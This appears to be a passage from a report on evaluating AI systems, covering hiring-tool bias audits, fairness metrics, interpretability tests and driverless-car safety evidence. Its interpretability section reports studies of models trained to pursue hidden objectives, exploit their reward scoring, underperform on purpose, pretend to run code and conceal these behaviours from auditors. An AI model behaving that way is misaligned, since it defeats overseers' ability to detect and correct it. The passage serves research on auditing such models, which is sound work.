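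Auditors may also pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, which can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then separately analysed each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. After correcting for the number of positions tested, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates.

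The pooled figure looks better because a position that favours a group can offset one that disfavours it. An employer that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each position separately. The city's guidance doesn't address the distinction between pooled and separate measurement.

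Overall hiring figures can also hide disparities at individual stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired. An audit of these figures alone would have cleared the agency because the difference was not statistically significant, but a step-by-step audit found five disparities. They came from the mix of vacancies, the keywords that staff chose, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and the employers' choices.

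### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, researchers searched for audits from 391 employers. Only 5% had posted one, according to *Applied and Filtered*. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 95% broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might have no covered tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be ignoring the rules. The researchers named this situation "null compliance".

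The audits they did find contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with an embarrassing result could reclassify its tool as exempt and publish nothing. The formula also raises the share of good ratios, since the most-selected group in any comparison has a ratio of 1 by definition.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, but audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier 96%, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

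The published ratios are often hard to rely on. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and the calculation excludes those people. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants in the most-selected group and 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a second group. The second group's ratio is 0.90. If another 20 applicants from the second group didn't state their race and the tool rejected them all, the group's actual selection rate would be 45 out of 120 and its ratio 0.75. If the tool selected all 20, the group's rate would be 1.08 times the first group's.

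Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published results and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, still much higher than a reader of the audits would guess.

The law allows an audit to use test data instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so those results provide no information about the hiring tool.

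Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the law's formula, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because the auditor had left the most-selected group out of the comparison. Several employers posted largely identical results, probably from pooled data, so applicants couldn't tell how the tool had performed at a particular company.

Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. The vendor's statement did not give applicants a good reason to trust the tool.

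### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and at first relied on complaints. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance because rejected applicants usually don't know why an employer turned them down. Some complaints may also have been lost. When auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

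In a December 2025 audit of the law's first two years, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

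The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November by the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner early that year. The firm tells clients to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't fix the median rule, the pooled data or the missing threshold.

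The federal position is unsettled. A 2025 executive order put disparate impact, the theory on which the four-fifths rule rests, under scrutiny, but private lawsuits continue. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

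### Three kinds of fairness that conflict

Even a perfectly enforced impact ratio would measure only one idea of fairness. Another is that a tool should make mistakes equally often in every group, and a third is that the applicants it recommends should be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. When the share of qualified applicants (the *base rate*) differs between groups, a useful but imperfect tool can't satisfy all three.

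Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 25 are. A tool selects 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are qualified. The table shows three ways it could treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B: equal error rates | Group B: equal selection rates | Group B: equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 50 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people among them | 40 | 20 | 23 | 16 |
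| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 80% | 80% | 92% | 64% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 20% | 20% | 36% | 5% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 80% | 57% | 46% | 80% |

If error rates are equal, qualified people have the same chance of being selected in either group, and so do unqualified people. But group B has fewer qualified people, so the tool selects fewer people from that group and the impact ratio is 0.70. Raising group B's selection rate to 50% adds 3 qualified people and 12 unqualified ones. If predictive value is equal instead, an employer can be equally confident in a recommended person from either group, but the tool rejects 9 of the 25 qualified people in group B, compared with 10 of the 50 in group A.

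The conflict follows from two formulas. Let p be the base rate, t the share of qualified people selected and f the share of unqualified people selected:

selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

predictive value = t × p / selection rate

When t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates are equal only if t = f, meaning the tool can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones. The predictive values are equal only if the tool selects no unqualified people (f = 0) or no qualified ones (t = 0). A perfect tool would therefore have equal error rates and predictive values but select the two groups at different rates. Auditors can't avoid this incompatibility, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes researchers have studied at length.

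There is a practical case for New York's choice of selection rates. The other two measures require auditors to know who was qualified, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. A record of who was "qualified" may also reflect the prejudices of the managers who made it. However, a tool that picked applicants at random would do well on New York's measure, with an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample, so an impact ratio needs to come with evidence that the tool can identify suitable people.

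Unlike New York City's law, the European Union's AI Act names no fairness metric for hiring systems, though it treats them as high-risk. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note this omission and worry that the ambiguity creates legal risk for companies. It also lets a company test several measures and report whichever makes its system look fairest.

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends choosing a fairness measure based on which mistake matters more and whether a person reviews the output. An employer that mainly wants to avoid missing qualified people, and has a recruiter checking the recommendations, should compare the share of qualified people selected in each group. If no one checks the recommendations, it may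 prefer to compare predictive values. This advice is sensible only if reviewers catch the tool's mistakes.

A framework that has to pick one measure should name it before testing, explain who the choice disadvantages, and publish the other measures where the data allow. A reader who saw only the table's impact ratio of 1.00 wouldn't know that more than half of the people selected from group B were unqualified.

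### Changing only the name

All of these measures are *parity tests*, which compare results across groups of applicants. If the results differ, the tool may be biased or the groups may differ in relevant ways, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. A *perturbation test* avoids this problem without requiring anyone to know who was qualified. It changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a CV, and checks whether the decision changes.

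Gao and colleagues ran such a test on 14 large language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, which produced 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

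The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave a positive answer 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues think changes in the later stages of training may explain the reversal, and they regard bias in either direction as unfair.

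OpenAI's next model in the study came out 14 months after GPT-3.5-turbo and had the opposite racial bias. An employer whose vendor switched models just after a yearly audit could therefore spend months relying on a result that showed bias in the wrong direction.

The average gap also understates how much names mattered. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), most of which cancelled out in the average. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs, about 2%. In each of these pairs, a candidate's chances depended on a name, so the IMDA guide's suggestion to report the share of decisions that change is a good one.

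Test format can matter as much as the names. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated this kind of experiment in hiring, lending and medical triage, using an analysis they had registered in advance. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction, while switching from rating applicants to ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt and one-word answers, so their exact percentages may not apply to a real hiring system.

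Parity and perturbation tests find different problems. If GPT-3.5-turbo's yes rate had been 50% for White-sounding names, its 2.12-point gap would have given Black-sounding names an impact ratio of about 0.96, which passes a four-fifths check. The pymetrics games contain no names to swap, so any bias has to come from the way people play, and only a comparison of real groups could reveal it.

Testers can extend perturbation tests by altering subtler clues, such as a career break to care for children. In a 2026 test of a job-matching feature on the Singapore recruitment site JobStreet, the testing company AIDX generated about 5,000 artificial profiles that varied in race, gender, language, education and the prestige of past employers. The report, *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, acknowledges that the test didn't cover age, disability or marital status. Local Law 144 omits much the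 same traits, although testers can easily add them to artificial profiles.

One test in Singapore's pilot programme for AI applications combined the two methods. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells software that scores candidates' answers to interview questions. To test it, a company called Asenion created artificial candidates of different genders and races, gave them identical answers, and compared their scores using impact ratios and the four-fifths rule, with New York's law in mind. The design isolates the effect of the demographic labels, but it can't detect whether the software marks down ways of speaking that are more common in one group.

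The four-fifths rule is also too lenient for this design. One reason to allow a margin is that some of the difference between groups of real applicants may reflect differences in their answers, but here the answers are identical. A ratio of 0.85 would pass, yet in a large enough sample it would mean that the software was penalizing people for their race or gender.

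## Interpretability: testing whether tools reveal a model's hidden behaviour

Swapping the names on two CVs can reveal that a model treats applicants differently, but not why. Researchers build interpretability tools to find the reason, often by looking inside the model, and developers already use them in safety work. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used such tools in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. One aim was to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, and nobody had another way to check the answer.

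An explanation of a model's behaviour can sound convincing and still be false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a unit inside the model that switches on whenever it picks the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the unit could represent either "doctor" or "male", and both explanations would fit the data. Only the first would mean that the model guesses gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses could show which explanation is right, but the training data would contain none. An evaluation framework therefore has to test the explanation method as well as the model.

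### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what produced the behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful.

One way to test faithfulness is to change the input. Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11. The model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which may have misled the model. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

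Researchers can also change the model's internal components. As a language model processes text, its components pass numbers called activations to one another. An explanation might name a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient for that behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit disabled / normal score)

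sufficiency = score with everything else disabled / normal score

Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. If it answers 18% correctly with the circuit disabled, the circuit's necessity is 0.8. If it answers 81% correctly with only the circuit working, the circuit's sufficiency is 0.9. Researchers should also disable random sets of components of the same size, because damage to any part of the model might lower the score.

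Researchers disable a model component by replacing its activations with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these substitutes can make a worse explanation look better. They compared circuits, the sets of components proposed to explain a behaviour, of equal size on tasks such as completing a range of years with a later year. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals outside it with substitutes and measuring how closely the output probabilities matched the intact model's. They then checked the circuits' answers on new prompts, in most tasks by counting how often they agreed with the intact model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automated methods found the circuits, the circuit with worse answers had the higher faithfulness score.

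Most of these mistakes were small. When the substitutes came from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit meant an average loss of about one to two percentage points. But the type of substitute can make a large difference. In a separate test on the year task, with circuits that the researchers had deliberately altered, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the substitutes came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. With zeros, the average loss was about 26 points.

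Geng and colleagues argue that because a circuit depends on signals from the rest of the model, it can score higher just by working well with artificial signals. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which gave them many chances to succeed, but every correction also had to work on new prompts. Their measure of which circuit was better also used substitute activations, so it is imperfect. A framework that accepts faithfulness scores should at least require results with several types of substitute activations.

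### The auditing game

Faithfulness scores are hard to check because nobody knows the true explanation. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by fixing the answer in advance. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then challenge investigators to find it without telling them what it is. A tool helps if investigators who have it succeed more often than those who don't.

Marks and colleagues describe the best-known early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the automated scoring used in its training and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later game, investigators with access only to the models' outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

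Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players know the answer once a game ends. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them run the same game thousands of times.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

AuditBench, released in February 2026, consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

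The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two methods of implanting it with two methods of concealing it. They implanted it by training the model either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour, either by only showing it examples of discreet answers or by also penalising confessions, which produced models that admitted less.

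The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. This scoring is generous, since the investigator could succeed with nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the test 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

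They tested 13 configurations. Some tools used only the target's outputs, and others read or altered its activations. The table gives the overall success rates for chat alone and five of the tools.

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Ordinary questions and answers | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Makes the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
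| Prefilling, with a helper | Dictates the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the tested model's outputs. In each, a second language model (the helper) writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the investigator. These tools did better because of the helper. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone.

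The gains also came mainly from models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models, probably because continuing raw text resembles how they learned it. The hardest targets were models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On those, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

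The five tools that used activations had mixed results. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, breaks activations into features that may correspond to concepts, such as "government regulation". An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but lowered it by three to four points on models penalised for confessing.

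AuditBench is weaker evidence about whether internal access is useful in principle, because better-designed internal tools might do better. The investigator could give the helper a hint about what to look for, but the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts. An investigator who suspected a bias about Russia, for example, couldn't use either tool to get readings on a question about Russia.

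### Good evidence, badly used

Some tools surfaced useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes.

In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the investigator never used it. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, and hid that it did so. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

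At other times the tools worked well. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For the document-trained version with weaker concealment, chat alone exposed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14. Prefilling with a helper did slightly better, with 15.

A framework should test a tool with the person or agent who will use it, because the tool's output alone doesn't show how much it helps that investigator. It should repeat the test when the investigator changes. Sheshadri and colleagues think helpers may matter less as agents become more capable.

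### Pando: what if the model explains itself?

A tool may appear to reveal a model's inner workings when asking the model a simple question would have produced the same answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026) designed *Pando* to test whether tools reveal more than such questions do. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of them. A car-buying model might answer yes only for red cars made after 2015.

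A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. The investigator, a pair of language models, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In some runs it also received the model's stated reason or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

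| Extra information | No training in explanation | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking models for their reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when those reasons were true, but did slightly more harm than good when they were false. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision, helped in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

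Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason by examining what the tools' readings depended on in the car-buying models. About 56% of the variation in relevance patching's readings reflected whether a piece of information affected the decision. For the *logit lens*, a tool that converts activations midway through a model into words, the figure was about 2%. Its readings depended much more on which piece of information was being tested, such as colour or year, whether or not the model used it.

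Even the gain from relevance patching deserves some caution. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten known decisions. Without access to the model's internals, it correctly predicted 78.5% of decisions for the models that gave false reasons, almost the same as relevance patching. The program had the advantage of a built-in assumption that the rule was a decision tree. Still, the result suggests that better reasoning about a model's outputs can sometimes replace examining its internals.

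An AI research agent ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to build a better investigator, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

The mistake about the random numbers came from a larger project, published in August 2026, in which Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator flag anything unexpected. The investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

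The researchers used the results of these experiments to test interpretability tools. A second AI agent read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. The researchers discarded cases in between.

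The agent could also consult one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. None of them improved its predictions. This result held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. It is more persuasive because members of the team had helped develop two of the three tools.

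The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. In the random-number example, a tool's output might mention that the model was representing "maximum" and "a range of values" without indicating that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

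The test has limits. The agent could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment. This ruled out steering and similar methods. Relevance patching, the most successful tool in Pando, was also not among the three tools tested. Anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see what happened, so the tools matter most for questions that can't be answered this way. Failure on questions with checkable answers is still a bad sign for those harder cases.

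### Are planted behaviours realistic?

The main objection to auditing games is that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour often leaves conspicuous traces, such as a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt, and that an investigator can succeed by looking for them. A natural behaviour may leave none, because its cause is an ordinary part of the prompt.

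In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which method is used to plant a behaviour in a model. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then trained 96 more models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, a process called distillation.

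The results of auditing games depend heavily on how the model was trained, as well as on the quality of the tools. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another trained model. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers blended the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how a natural behaviour might arise. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest or hardest to detect.

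One reply is that this bias makes failures more informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to solve harder, real cases. That seems right for most tools, but a tool that exposes 80% of planted behaviours might still expose far fewer natural ones.

Failures can also mislead if the model barely shows the planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one used for the main results. They decided beforehand that a model should show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may have failed because the behaviour was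 too weak to detect.

The better response is to test tools on natural behaviours as well. Kane and colleagues did this with their own method. It briefly trains a model to show a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should learn it faster. Other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of its fully trained level for pretending to run code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

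This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't perfect because developers usually train models to avoid abuse and drug advice, which may make those behaviours harder to learn. The method also requires an investigator to suspect a particular behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What a framework can require now

In November, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposed that evaluators grade interpretability methods by the strength of the evidence behind them, using a five-tier framework called TRUST.

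| Tier | Evidence that a method needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful and useful for the task |
| 2. Expert review | Independent experts check the explanations, ideally without knowing which are genuine |
| 3. Shared meaning | Explanations are stable, and different readers understand them in the same way |
| 4. Transfer | The method works on dozens of tasks, including some with known answers |
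| 5. Prospective tests | The explanations lead to new predictions or actions that later prove successful |

The tiers clarify how much a result proves. Success in an auditing game is evidence for Tier 4 because the correct answer is known, but it is only weak evidence that experts can use the tool or that its findings hold up in real use.

Sanchez and Yu grade each tier as "robust", "partial" or "unaddressed", which leaves much to judgement. Of their four example methods, the iterative random forest, which biologists have used to find interactions between genes, gets the highest grades. Yu helped develop all four methods, and this one inspired the framework, so its high grades are weak evidence that the tiers work. The method's "robust" grade on Tier 5 rests partly on a study in which laboratory experiments confirmed four of five predictions. With so few predictions, the 95% Wilson interval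 for the success rate runs from about 38% to 96%.

Barez and colleagues offer more precise measures, including the formulas for necessity and sufficiency, but concede that any pass mark may be arbitrary for now. A framework can nevertheless set requirements for the test itself:

1. The developer states a claim that a test could disprove. "This feature represents deception" is too vague. "Disabling this feature will halve the number of false statements" is testable.
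2. An investigator with the tool competes against one without it, and both may put the same number of questions to the model. Pando shows why this comparison matters.
3. The test includes behaviours planted by several training methods, after a check that each model really shows its behaviour, and some natural behaviours too.
4. The report gives false accusations as well as successes, and results for each type of model as well as the average.

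A framework also needs a rule for what follows from an audit. Testers can often confirm a positive finding by prompting the model, but a clean result is much harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58% of them, as the best tool in AuditBench did, and raises no false alarms. It would clear 942 models, of which 42, or 4.5%, would still have a hidden behaviour. On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, 8% of the cleared models would have a hidden behaviour, compared with 10% of all models before the audit.

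## Functional safety: testing driverless cars

Interpretability tools can't yet reliably show what a model will do, so engineers need other evidence that a model can drive a car safely. They start from functional safety, a discipline developed for industrial machinery. It covers the part of safety that depends on a system, or the safeguards around it, working correctly when a hazard arises.

### How engineers show that a machine is safe

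Engineers begin with a *hazard analysis*, which lists what could go wrong, how often and how badly. For example, a factory press can crush a worker's hand. If a worker reaches under it about once a year, and the tolerable limit is one injury in 1,000 years, the safeguard's required failure rate is at most one failure in 1,000 uses.

The safeguard might be a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand breaks its beam. The engineers need evidence that the design meets the required rate, such as failure data for the sensor. If one sensor misses one hand in 100, they can fit two. If the sensors fail independently, both will miss only one hand in 10,000.

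This calculation suits parts that wear out at random. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same fault recurs whenever the same conditions do. Engineers control them by writing a complete specification and checking the program against it.

Learned models fit this method badly. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a model on examples instead. If the examples lack an important case, developers have no specification to check them against. The overall failure rate also depends on where and when people use the car. A model might detect 99.9% of pedestrians by day but miss half of those who push a bicycle across an unlit road. A second model helps less than a second sensor, because two models trained on the same pictures will often miss the same people.

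### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO and IEC, which set international standards for industry and electrical engineering, took up these problems in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Engineers usually call this technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 deals with three uses:

1. AI performs the safety function itself. For example, a neural network spots a pedestrian and triggers the emergency brake.
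2. A conventional safeguard protects people from equipment that AI controls. For example, a laser scanner cuts the power to an AI-guided warehouse robot when someone comes close.
3. Engineers use AI as a tool to design or develop a safety function.

ISO/IEC (2024) grades each use of AI by how much it can affect safety. At Level A1, the AI can make decisions within the safety system. At Level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it can't affect the safety function.

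AI technology also falls into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which can include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand. Class II needs extra methods of design and testing. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to belong to Class II or III. A Class III model is acceptable only at Level D, with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

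That is practical for a warehouse robot, because a scanner can detect anyone nearby and a stationary robot is safe. A car on a freeway is much harder to protect this way. The safeguard has to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag, which again requires a learned model, and stopping in a fast lane can be as dangerous as continuing. A human supervisor isn't always a reliable safeguard either. ISO/IEC gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, can't understand why the car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

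TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because industries find it hard to adopt AI in safety-critical systems while the general functional safety standards don't fully cover it. DIN, BSI's German counterpart, says in its project listing *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses and that engineers will apply them together with existing standards. Part 3, a set of worked examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

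### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A company might hope to avoid these difficulties by driving its cars until their record is proof enough. Suppose a car has a chance r of killing someone in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n. Testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r if a car that dangerous would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

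(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

In other words, n miles without a death put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the death rate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars match that rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The paper also calculates the distances for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding questions.

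| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a record with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% safer than people (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

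An evaluator can count a software agent's unsafe steps in a short test, but road deaths are so rare that even 275 million miles may be too few to show that a driverless car is as safe as human drivers. The test allows no deaths over that distance. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three on average, so it would fail 95% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the human death rate would still fail about 26% of the time. A single death would raise the upper bound on the car's death rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the testers would then need about 435 million miles in total.

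On a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the comparison holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A million miles on dry suburban roads are weak evidence of how a car drives in snow. A software update can also make earlier results out of date, as with the council's chatbot.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They called for simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Because accidents are rare, scenario tests create dangerous situations on purpose. Safety cases combine several kinds of evidence when none is sufficient alone.

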